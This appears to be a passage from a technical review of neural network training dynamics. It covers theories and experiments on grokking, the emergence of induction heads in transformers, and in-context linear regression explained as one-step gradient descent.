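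Levi and colleagues call grokking in their model an artifact of how they define accuracy, but that description doesn't fit the model of Xu and colleagues, where the test loss itself stays high. It also doesn't fit the linear classifier in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026). Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary between the classes dominate the classifier's updates. If one class has more of these examples, they push the boundary off centre. The shift fades only as the weights grow, and they grow logarithmically. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers.

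### From fixed features to learned ones

Linear models have no features to learn, but neural networks do. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that grokking happens when a network starts learning features late. With large starting weights or a large output scale, a network at first behaves approximately as

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

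where w₀ stands for the starting weights. The network can fit data in this "lazy" regime, but it is only adjusting how it combines a fixed set of features, given by the gradient at w₀. In the later "rich" regime, the features themselves change.

Their toy model has N hidden neurons and D inputs:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(w_i·x), with φ(h) = h + (c/2)h²

The network has to learn y = ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction β. This takes on the order of D²/(2c) examples with fixed features, or 10,000 for D = 100 and c = ½, but a number proportional to D can be enough if the network learns its features. Grokking is possible between these two amounts, where the network has enough data to generalize only if it changes its features.

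Let m be the average of the neurons' weight vectors w_i, and M the average of w_i w_iᵀ. The test loss is exactly

¼(tr A / D)² + |A|²/(2D²) + α²|m|²/D, where A = αcM − ββᵀ

The last term measures the linear part of the output, which is useless here because the target is purely quadratic. In the main experiment, the network began by fitting the training data with a linear function, which raised the test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), M began to line up with β and the test loss fell. The formula gives the loss for any weights but doesn't describe how m and M change during training, and Kumar and colleagues have no formula for when the transition happens.

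Kumar and colleagues predicted that a larger output scale α, which keeps the network lazy for longer, would lengthen the delay before generalization, and that a small enough α would remove it. Both predictions held on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues also observed grokking without weight decay on addition modulo 23, while the overall size of the weights grew, so explanations that require weights to shrink can't cover every case. *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking is a symptom of poor initialization and that researchers can avoid it by starting in the rich regime.

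### Early and late biases

Lyu and colleagues did derive a time for the transition. They multiply the starting weights by a large factor α, apply weak weight decay λ, and assume that multiplying all the weights by k multiplies the output by a fixed power of k. At first the weights keep their direction and only shrink, approximately as αe^(−λt). While they are large, tiny changes of direction are enough to fit the training data, so the network stays lazy. This ends when αe^(−λt) falls to about one, at

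t ≈ (1/λ) ln α

They proved that, in the limit of large α, the network is still lazy shortly before this time. Shortly after it, the network reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data or, in classification, for the largest margin.

One test was a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of its entries known. A lazy network fills in every missing entry with zero, while the solution with the smallest weights can recover the table. With α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts a transition after about 230,000 steps. The training loss fell within about ten steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million. The prediction is too early by a factor of about four, although α = 10 is far from the limit that the proof assumes.

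The late solution doesn't always generalize better. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suited the lazy solution, and the network's test accuracy reached 100% before dropping to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". The training method causes the transition, but whether it improves test accuracy depends on the data.

The proof's first-order conditions don't guarantee the best solution, and it requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. Xu and colleagues add that nobody has yet proved the whole sequence, from fitting the data to generalizing late, for a network that moves from the lazy to the rich regime. The role of weight decay is also unsettled. When Lyu and colleagues removed it, their modular addition network still generalized eventually, but gradually, which suggests that weight decay is one of several things that can move a network out of the lazy regime.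 According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it remains unclear whether changes in weight size cause delayed generalization or only accompany it.

### A phase transition in the amount of data

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, leave training time out of the theory. They add noise to gradient descent and run it until the weights settle into a stable distribution, then ask how this distribution changes with the number of examples n, the noise σ² and the number of neurons N. For a network with d inputs that learns a cubic function of one direction, they combine these into a single number:

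u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

where σ_a² sets the scale of the output weights. Below a critical value of u, about 30 in their example, every neuron's weights fluctuate around zero overlap with the target direction. At the critical value, two more equally likely states appear, in which a neuron points along the target direction or opposite to it. Some neurons then switch while others stay behind, much as water droplets form in vapour. With still more data, all the neurons align with the target.

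Doubling the number of examples or using a quarter as many neurons quadruples u. The theory does not predict how many training steps generalization takes. Its main approximation also replaces the finite training set with an average over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. Rubin and colleagues therefore explain why features can appear abruptly as data are added, but not why a network that has already fitted its data generalizes late.

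### Whether grokking marks the discovery of an algorithm

A sudden rise in test accuracy alone can't establish that a network has just discovered the algorithm for its task, because the linear models produce the same accuracy curves when there is no algorithm to discover.

A linear model can't explain grokking on modular addition, because it can't solve the task. With one-hot inputs, it scores each answer as a contribution from a plus a contribution from b. Over the whole addition table, the total score of the right answers equals the total score of the answers that are one too high, because both totals pair each value of a and each value of b with every possible answer exactly once. The right answers therefore can't all have the highest score. Hidden neurons are necessary, although this argument doesn't show that their features must change during training.

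The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues supply that evidence, since the Fourier mechanism was growing while the test loss was still flat. This is evidence that the network acquires an algorithm, but also that it starts doing so before the jump. Gradual hidden progress alone wouldn't show that a network is acquiring an algorithm, because the logarithm of the linear model's test loss also falls steadily throughout. The modular network differs in that its progress measures track particular frequencies, and removing those frequencies destroys its performance.

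### How large a model must be to grok

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) treat grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table modulo a prime p, with ten random seeds for each combination. The generalization time is the number of epochs the network takes to get 99% of the held-out pairs right. To measure the memorization time, they replaced the answers with random labels, which the network could only memorize.

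In Song and Ye's experiments, grokking began close to the model size at which memorization became faster than generalization. Across ten primes, these two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, though the size at which grokking began was typically about 32% smaller. Grokking did not begin as soon as a model was large enough to store its training set. Song and Ye measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize the training set for p = 113, which contains about 43,300 bits. Models well above this size still generalized without a delay.

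For a model with P parameters, they fitted

generalization time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

memorization time = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the training set would fill. The fitted laws give the following times in epochs.

| Parameters | p = 113: generalize | p = 113: memorize | p = 199: generalize | p = 199: memorize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 79 | 51 | 61 | about 60,000 |
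| 1 million | 21 | 7 | 16 | 58 |
| 3 million | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 million | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

For p = 113, the laws predict grokking in models with about 240,000 to 5 million parameters, where memorization is faster than generalization. A larger prime gives a larger training set, which takes longer to memorize but, according to the fit, less time to generalize from. The predicted range of model sizes for grokking therefore narrows as p grows and disappears at p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193).

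Experiments with larger primes confirmed the narrowing but not the exact limit. Consistent grokking, which Song and Ye define as a delay in all ten seeds, still occurred at p = 173, 181 and 191, but at no tested size for 193, 197 or 199. The laws were fitted to data rather than derived, and they need new constants for each training setup. Tests with different starting weights and depths were inconclusive, so it is still unclear how the race relates to the lazy and rich regimes.

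### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Language models usually train on each piece of text about once, so the training loss is measured on text that is new to the model. There is no separate test set for the same task. Researchers therefore have to redefine grokking to look for it in pretraining.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Such a model sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues counted a training passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmarks of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

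By these measures, OLMoE didn't grok all at once. Li and colleagues then grouped the passages by when the model memorized them, grouped the test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and matched passage groups to question groups with similar content. In the matched groups they show, test accuracy rose after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorized later. They call this local grokking. After the loss levelled off, different passages also came to use more similar sequences of experts. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the model was finding structure the passages share.

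The evidence for a sudden jump is weak. The questions are grouped by the checkpoint at which they became stable, so each group's accuracy rises at its checkpoint by construction. "Memorized" also has an unusual meaning, because a passage counts as memorized once its loss is low, which can happen before the model has seen it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization.

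Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize the OLMoE study for having no validation split and for fine-tuning the checkpoints, which makes it unclear whether the effect comes from pretraining. They trained their own models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. Every 100 steps, they tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The pairs came from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of grammatical contrasts.

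They divided the pairs by exposure instead of into a training set and a test set. A pair counts as exposed if its critical phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", appears word for word in the training text. The lag is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed ones. The main results come from three training runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

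| Grammatical contrast | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" constructions | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

Only these six sets met the selection criteria, which excluded contrasts the model learned very early or not at all. Muckatira and colleagues dropped the set with no lag from their main analysis. In the other five, random divisions of the same sizes did not reproduce the lags. The probability margin between correct and incorrect sentences also generally grew over the same period, so the improvement wasn't just an effect of the 80% threshold.

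But random divisions don't rule out differences in word frequency. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. It would then do better on the exposed pairs without having memorized any phrase. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases made of equally common words would help separate memorization from the effect of word frequency.

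### Whether it is the same phenomenon

In the pretraining results, as in grokking, performance on one set of examples improves later than performance on a related set. But in the original grokking experiments, a network had fitted a fixed set of examples after many repetitions while performing near chance on the rest, and neither pretraining study shows this. In the OLMoE study, the training loss and the benchmarks measure different tasks. In the grammar study, the model was still early in learning, and the exposed phrases were part of the running text, not examples it had fully fitted.

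The solvable accounts haven't passed a test in pretraining either. They predict that the delay should change with weight decay, the size of the starting weights, the output scale or the amount of data per parameter. Li and colleagues analysed a single training run, and Muckatira and colleagues compared three model sizes without testing any of these predictions.

The race described by Song and Ye suggests that grokking should be rare in pretraining. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with 60 million parameters could store about 47 million bits, but its 200 million training tokens would take up 200 million bits even at one bit per token. The comparison is rough because Song and Ye measured the capacity of much smaller networks, but a model whose training data so far exceeds its capacity can't memorize the whole set first and generalize later. It could still memorize text that recurs often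 and generalize from it later, so local grokking remains possible. On the present evidence, the pretraining results are better described as delayed transfer between related examples than as grokking in the original sense.

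## Induction heads: a two-layer circuit and its sudden appearance

It is doubtful that language models grok during pretraining, but early in training they abruptly become much better at using earlier text in the context. Attention heads that copy repeated sequences appear at about the same time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had already described these induction heads in small transformers without MLP layers, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Given a sequence A B … A, an induction head raises the model's predicted probability of B. For example, "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens and occurs several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the first occurrence, a model with induction heads can complete the name more easily.

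### Two heads and three products

The circuit needs two layers because an attention head scores a position using only the contents of that position and the current one. At first, B and the second A have nothing in common, so no head in the first layer can tell that B once followed A. The circuit gets around this in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. At B's position, it adds a copy of A to the residual stream.
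2. At the second A, the induction head compares its query with keys built from these copies. The match is at B's position.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, B, to the output.

Each step depends on one product of weight matrices. Let t_a be the vector of token a, p_i the vector of position i, and u_c the output vector that gives token c its score. W_Q and W_K are a head's query and key matrices, and W_OV is the combined matrix that turns an attended vector into the head's output. With 1 for the previous-token head and 2 for the induction head, the circuit needs

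- p_iᵀ W_Q1ᵀ W_K1 p_j to be large only when j = i − 1;
- t_aᵀ W_Q2ᵀ W_K2 W_OV1 t_b to be large only when a = b;
- u_cᵀ W_OV2 t_b to be large only when c = b.

Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and found this pattern in its weights, along with some noise from the random initial weights and the training steps.

The second product has to be larger for longer texts. If the matching position scores s and 499 other positions score zero, the softmax gives the match an attention weight of e^s/(e^s + 499). This weight is 50% when s is about 6.2 and 95% when s is about 9.2.

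In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported how well this description fits other two-layer transformers. The group replaced a head's attention scores with idealized ones and compared the effect on loss with that of removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and the first token in the text recovered about 65%, and matching on two tokens instead of one recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

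Other weights can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a mechanism that uses token positions. The earlier head attends to the previous A and copies its position forward, and the induction head then attends to the token after that A.

### The evidence from 34 transformers

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They could not read the circuit from the weights of large models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raise the predicted probability of that following token. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

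In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens (1–2% of the way through training for the large models). Before this window, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of that size corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The loss curve also had a bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

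The evidence that the change is abrupt is stronger for small models than for large ones. The researchers saved 200 copies of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, with the number of training steps doubling between saves, so only one or two copies of a large model fall within the window in which the change occurs. Another limitation is that models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, although the jump also occurred in small models trained on a different dataset.

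To test whether the circuit causes the jump, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

k_j becomes s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

The head learns a value of s between 0 and 1. Mixing the keys replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer transformers developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and two-layer transformers developed it earlier than usual. This shows that making induction easier is enough to make the jump happen earlier, but larger models could also use other mechanisms.

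Removing the heads from a trained model is a more direct test. When Olsson and colleagues did this in small transformers without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They didn't run the test on their large models because the compute it requires grows as the number of parameters to the power 4/3, so a model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much.

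| Claim | Small, no MLP layers | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also gave examples from the 13-billion-parameter model of heads that copy random sequences but match more abstract patterns in ordinary text. One head attended to the corresponding word in a passage that appeared in English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "January bird" and "April fish", each followed by a number identifying its pattern. The head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same pattern. These examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but they cover only a few tasks. Olsson and colleagues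 acknowledged that other circuits made of several heads might form in the same period of training, and that large models can hold more of these circuits.

### From thousands of weights to nineteen

Muşat and colleagues derived a formula for when the circuit forms, which Olsson and colleagues did not have. The formula applies to a simpler task, in which the network reads N pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors with D entries. The transformer has two attention layers and a linear output layer, with 28D² weights in total, or 114,688 for D = 64. It appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, to keep different kinds of information separate.

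The reduction to 19 numbers relies on rotational symmetry. Suppose someone rotates every item and label vector in the same way. The original vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, so the rotated data have the same statistics and the average gradient stays the same. But for the block of weights that compares items and labels with one another, a rotation or reflection E also changes the gradient G into EGEᵀ. Therefore

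EGEᵀ = G, for every E

If E flips the sign of one coordinate, the off-diagonal entries in that coordinate's row and column change sign, so they must be zero. If E swaps two coordinates, the corresponding diagonal entries trade places, so they must be equal. The matrix is therefore a multiple of the identity, which a single number can describe.

A similar argument shows that the blocks linking items or labels to positions are zero. Each block that compares positions needs two numbers, because a fixed matrix relates an item's position to its label's. The whole network is described by 3 numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. Weights that start at zero have this structure, and every update preserves it.

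This proof assumes that the network trains on the average over all possible data. In experiments with ordinary random samples, the trained weights still had the predicted structure, and only three of the 19 numbers were large at the end:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it;
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose copied item matches;
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

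When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner.

### How long the circuit takes to form

To calculate the timing, Muşat and colleagues let only α, β and γ learn, made all the vectors exactly perpendicular, and always asked about the last pair. With untrained attention, the second layer returns the average of everything in the prompt, in which the correct label has a share of about 1/(2N). For large N, the gradient of the squared error then gives

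dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/N

so γ reaches ½ after about 0.69N units of time. The network has learned to output a weak mixture of all the labels it has seen.

Attending to the right label becomes useful for the second layer only at this point. The signal for learning this is much weaker, because the untrained first layer also returns an average, to which the matching item contributes little. The gradient for β is therefore proportional to 1/N², and β emerges in a time proportional to N². Once β and γ are in place, α has a strong gradient and emerges quickly. The network therefore learns the steps in the reverse of the order in which it carries them out.

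For large N, the training time needed to form the complete circuit is proportional to N², so a prompt with ten times as many pairs needs about a hundred times as much training. Experiments with the same simplified network agreed with this. The result gives the growth rate but not an exact formula for the whole training path.

### Why the loss drops suddenly

In a 2023 model of in-context classification, Gautam Reddy had described the attention scores with three parameters that correspond to α, β and γ. Reddy attributed the abrupt drop in loss to nested steps, each working on the output of the one before. Reddy chose the three parameters directly, whereas Muşat and colleagues explain how such parameters arise from gradient descent.

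Muşat and colleagues train all the parts together, which makes it hard to see how each contributes to the delay. Singh and colleagues separate them with a toy model in which three learned vectors multiply one another. In its simplest version, three numbers a, b and c start at 0.01 and are trained to make their product equal 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Under gradient flow, the product is still only 0.001 at t = 90, but reaches ½ at about t = 99. If c starts at its final value of 1, the product reaches ½ at t = 4.6. If b and c both start at 1, it reaches ½ at t = 0.7, and the loss falls smoothly from the start. A sudden drop in loss can therefore come from parts that would each learn gradually on their own.

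Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-layer transformer that saw two labelled images and had to label a third. At first it guessed between the two labels and was right 50% of the time, then its accuracy jumped to 99.99%. The researchers identified three parts of the circuit: copying the previous token, matching it, and copying the label to the output. The network learned either the matching part or the output part without a clear jump when they supplied the other two parts from the start of training. Adding more kinds of images slowed learning of the matching part, and adding more labels slowed learning of the output part, so the timing depends on more than the length of the prompt.

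They also found that several induction heads formed and that their effects added up. Accuracy was about 98% both when they removed the strongest head and when they kept it but removed all the others in its layer. Removing one head from a language model can therefore make induction look unimportant, because the remaining heads can still perform it. The model of Muşat and colleagues has one head per layer, so it cannot predict how many will form.

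### Proofs for Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on certain earlier tokens. If every training sequence has its own random probabilities, a transformer has to estimate them from the sequence itself. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, an experimental study from 2024, found that transformers trained on such data first predict each token from its overall frequency in the sequence, then abruptly switch to using the preceding token.

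Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, proved that training converges for a transformer on chains with any fixed number of parents. They identify three stages:

1. The MLP layer learns which earlier positions contain the parents.
2. Each head in the first attention layer learns to copy one parent.
3. The second attention layer becomes more selective, giving more weight to positions whose parents match those of the next token.

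A single parent produces an ordinary induction head, while several parents produce a generalized one that matches a combination of earlier tokens and then predicts what followed.

This model includes an MLP layer and normalization, which Muşat and colleagues leave out, but its attention is simplified in that the first layer attends by relative position alone. The MLP layer also has a special polynomial form. The proof applies to layers trained in stages, whereas a language model updates all its weights at once. The data are also easier to learn from than ordinary text, because the parents are in the same relative positions in every sequence, while the positions of the words that matter for a prediction in ordinary text vary from sentence to sentence.

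### The circuit and the early jump in language models

Induction heads are easy to find in trained language models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how strongly heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The highest score in each of eight small open models was between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. When the researchers built a dedicated copying component into such models, only four induction heads formed and the models copied better. The ordinary models therefore seem to spread copying over many heads, as the small transformer of Singh and colleagues did.

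These measurements confirm how the heads behave, but not that the three weight products have the predicted form, which is much harder to check when MLP layers also change the residual stream.

The timing has also held up. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion of about 300 billion training tokens. This is close to the window Olsson and colleagues found in different models. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints, so they couldn't measure exactly how abrupt the rise was.

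*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) links when induction heads appear to batch size (the amount of text per update) and context length, regardless of model size. This supports the idea that context length matters, but Muşat and colleagues tested their N² law only in their simplified network. They suggest that repetitions in real text tend to come in bursts, which would make the effective context shorter than the full context.

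A sudden jump could also come from unusual training data that happened to arrive at the right moment. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training sample strengthened the induction heads, then retrained the models on altered data. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect.

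Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings. The influential samples were spread evenly over training, with no cluster around the jump. Those from steps 1,000–1,100 or 1,900–2,000 also worked when the researchers moved them to steps 1,400–1,500. Induction scores kept rising even when the model trained on only 5% of the samples in that window. These results fit the toy models, in which steady training on unchanging data produces a sudden improvement.

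The repetitive structure mattered more than the content. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model write programs that generated artificial text with similar patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the training window by 10–16% in the four models, including from 0.432 to 0.485 in the 14-million-parameter model. The 160-million-parameter model gained 9.8% from patterns found with this small model, but only 2.6% from patterns found with the larger model itself.

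### Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

Chen, Luo and Pan also found that in-context learning improved when they changed the training text to strengthen the induction heads, and worsened when they changed it to weaken them. Like Olsson and colleagues, they measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on late and early tokens. Their finding is better evidence of a causal link than two changes happening at the same point in training, but altering the text can affect more than one mechanism, and they acknowledge that hidden factors remain possible.

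The measure also leaves out much of what people usually mean by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues got about the same score for a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted tokens better throughout the text, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. A score based on the 50th and 500th tokens does not capture that early gain.

Yin and Steinhardt instead tested few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains ten worked examples and then a new question. After examples such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", the model might have to complete "tall →". Exact copying doesn't help because neither "tall" nor "short" has appeared before. The model could use a function vector, an activation that represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find the heads that carry these vectors, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's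 output over normal prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The heads that raised it most are called function-vector heads.

One study compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing induction heads could also damage function vectors.

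To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally. On the loss-based measure, however, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew.

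This helps explain earlier results that seemed to favour induction heads. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), Crosbie and Shutova found that removing a small share of strong induction heads cut the benefit of worked examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. They did not separate out the heads that also carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison favors function-vector heads on few-shot tests because they selected those heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads for copying random text. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Not ablating the heads that rank high on both measures may also leave intact the abstract induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described. The results are strong evidence against literal copying as the main mechanism for few-shot tasks,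 but weaker evidence against induction defined more broadly.

Even copying depends on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* compared the damage from removing the strongest induction head with the damage from removing random heads in several small models. The difference was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M but weak in the GPT-2 models, perhaps because other heads took over. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage as removing the induction head.

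Function-vector heads also develop later. In the Pythia models, they began to strengthen around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when the induction heads appeared, then rose gradually. Many function-vector heads had started out as strong induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no cases of the reverse. They suggest that induction is a simpler first version that helps a model learn function vectors. Some heads may instead do both jobs. Neither account explains all the results, since some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and removing heads with little sign of induction still hurts few-shot accuracy. Suppressing induction heads during training would show whether function vectors need them.

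The solved models couldn't have predicted function-vector heads. In the task Muşat and colleagues used, the correct label always follows an earlier copy of the item, so a network doesn't need to represent anything more general than copying. A toy model of few-shot learning needs a task whose answer doesn't appear in the prompt, such as regression on new numbers.

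## In-context linear regression and the gradient-descent account

In-context linear regression is a task that a network can't solve by copying, as an induction head does. The prompt holds N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), followed by a query x_query without its y. Within a prompt, one hidden vector w connects all the pairs:

y_i = w·x_i

Each prompt uses a different linear rule w, so a network can't store the rule in its weights and has to estimate it from the example pairs in the prompt. Garg and colleagues introduced this test in 2022 and found that transformers trained on it make predictions close to those of ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear rule to data.

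### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, wrote down weights with which a single layer of linear attention makes such a prediction. Without a softmax, the layer adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. Suppose that each token holds a pair (x_i, y_i) and the last token holds (x_query, 0). The keys and queries pick out the x part of a token, the values pick out the y part, and the output matrix multiplies the total by η/N. The layer then fills the empty slot with

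ŷ = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_query)

One step of gradient descent on a linear model v·x, starting from v = 0, gives the same number. With the loss (1/2N) Σ (v·x_i − y_i)², the gradient at v = 0 is −(1/N) Σ y_i x_i, so a step with learning rate η gives v = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i. The linear model's prediction for the query is then the formula above. This linear model exists only in the activations.

For example, let the pairs be (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. The hidden rule is y = 2x, so the answer is 6. The formula gives

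(η/2) × (2×1 + 4×2) × 3 = 15η

which is correct at η = 0.4. Now double every input under the same rule, so that the pairs are (2, 4) and (4, 8) and the query is 6. The answer is 12, but the layer predicts (0.4/2) × (4×2 + 8×4) × 6 = 48.

The right learning rate depends on the size of the inputs. In the first prompt the average of x² is 2.5, so η should be 1/2.5 = 0.4. In the second prompt the average is 10, so η should be 0.1. Least squares accounts for input size by dividing Σ y_i x_i by the prompt's own Σ x_i², which gives 10/5 = 2 for the first prompt and 40/20 = 2 for the second. One layer of linear attention can multiply and add but can't divide, so training has to build a fixed learning rate into the weights, and the best value depends on the training inputs.

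When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer, it closely matched their construction, and its loss rose when they changed the range of the inputs. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proved that this construction is optimal for uncorrelated Gaussian inputs.

### The solution that training reaches

In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett worked out the weights at the end of training. They assume bell-curve inputs with covariance matrix Λ, labels without noise, N pairs in every training prompt and an unlimited supply of prompts. For a new prompt with M pairs, the trained layer predicts

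ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ y_i x_i, where Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I

and tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. The matrix Γ⁻¹ takes the place of the learning rate and can differ between directions. For very long training prompts, Γ is close to Λ.

With d uncorrelated inputs of variance one, Γ⁻¹ is the single number 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N). For 20 inputs and training prompts of N = 40 pairs, this is about 0.66. This small step is best for 40 pairs because their sum is a noisy estimate, but the layer uses the same step on much longer test prompts. Even with unlimited pairs in the test prompt, its predictions would be 34% too small. Training on prompts of 100 pairs would reduce the shortfall to 17%.

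The trained layer still works after several changes between training and testing. If the labels are noisy or follow a nonlinear rule, its predictions approach those of the best linear fit when the prompts are long. It also works when the query comes from a different distribution than the pairs. But multiplying all the inputs by c makes the layer predict c² times the right answer. In the example, c was 2, so the layer predicted 48 instead of 12.

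Training on varied inputs doesn't fix this. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett let the variance λ of each input direction change from prompt to prompt, following an exponential distribution with mean one. For long prompts, the layer predicts aλ times the correct contribution from that direction, where a is a fixed multiplier. The loss is lowest at a = E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6, or one third, because prompts with large inputs dominate the squared error. The predicted contribution is then correct at λ = 3, a third of the correct value at λ = 1 and twice the correct value at λ = 6.

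Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also trained larger networks, with the architecture of GPT-2, on regression prompts with 20 inputs, and these did better. After training on a fixed input distribution, they handled moderately varied inputs but failed when the test variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied inputs helped, but the networks still did worse than least squares at nine times the variance. Their error also jumped when the test prompt had more pairs than the training prompts. The researchers suspect the position encodings are the cause, since training never updates the encodings for positions that don't appear in the training prompts.

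### From known tasks to new ones

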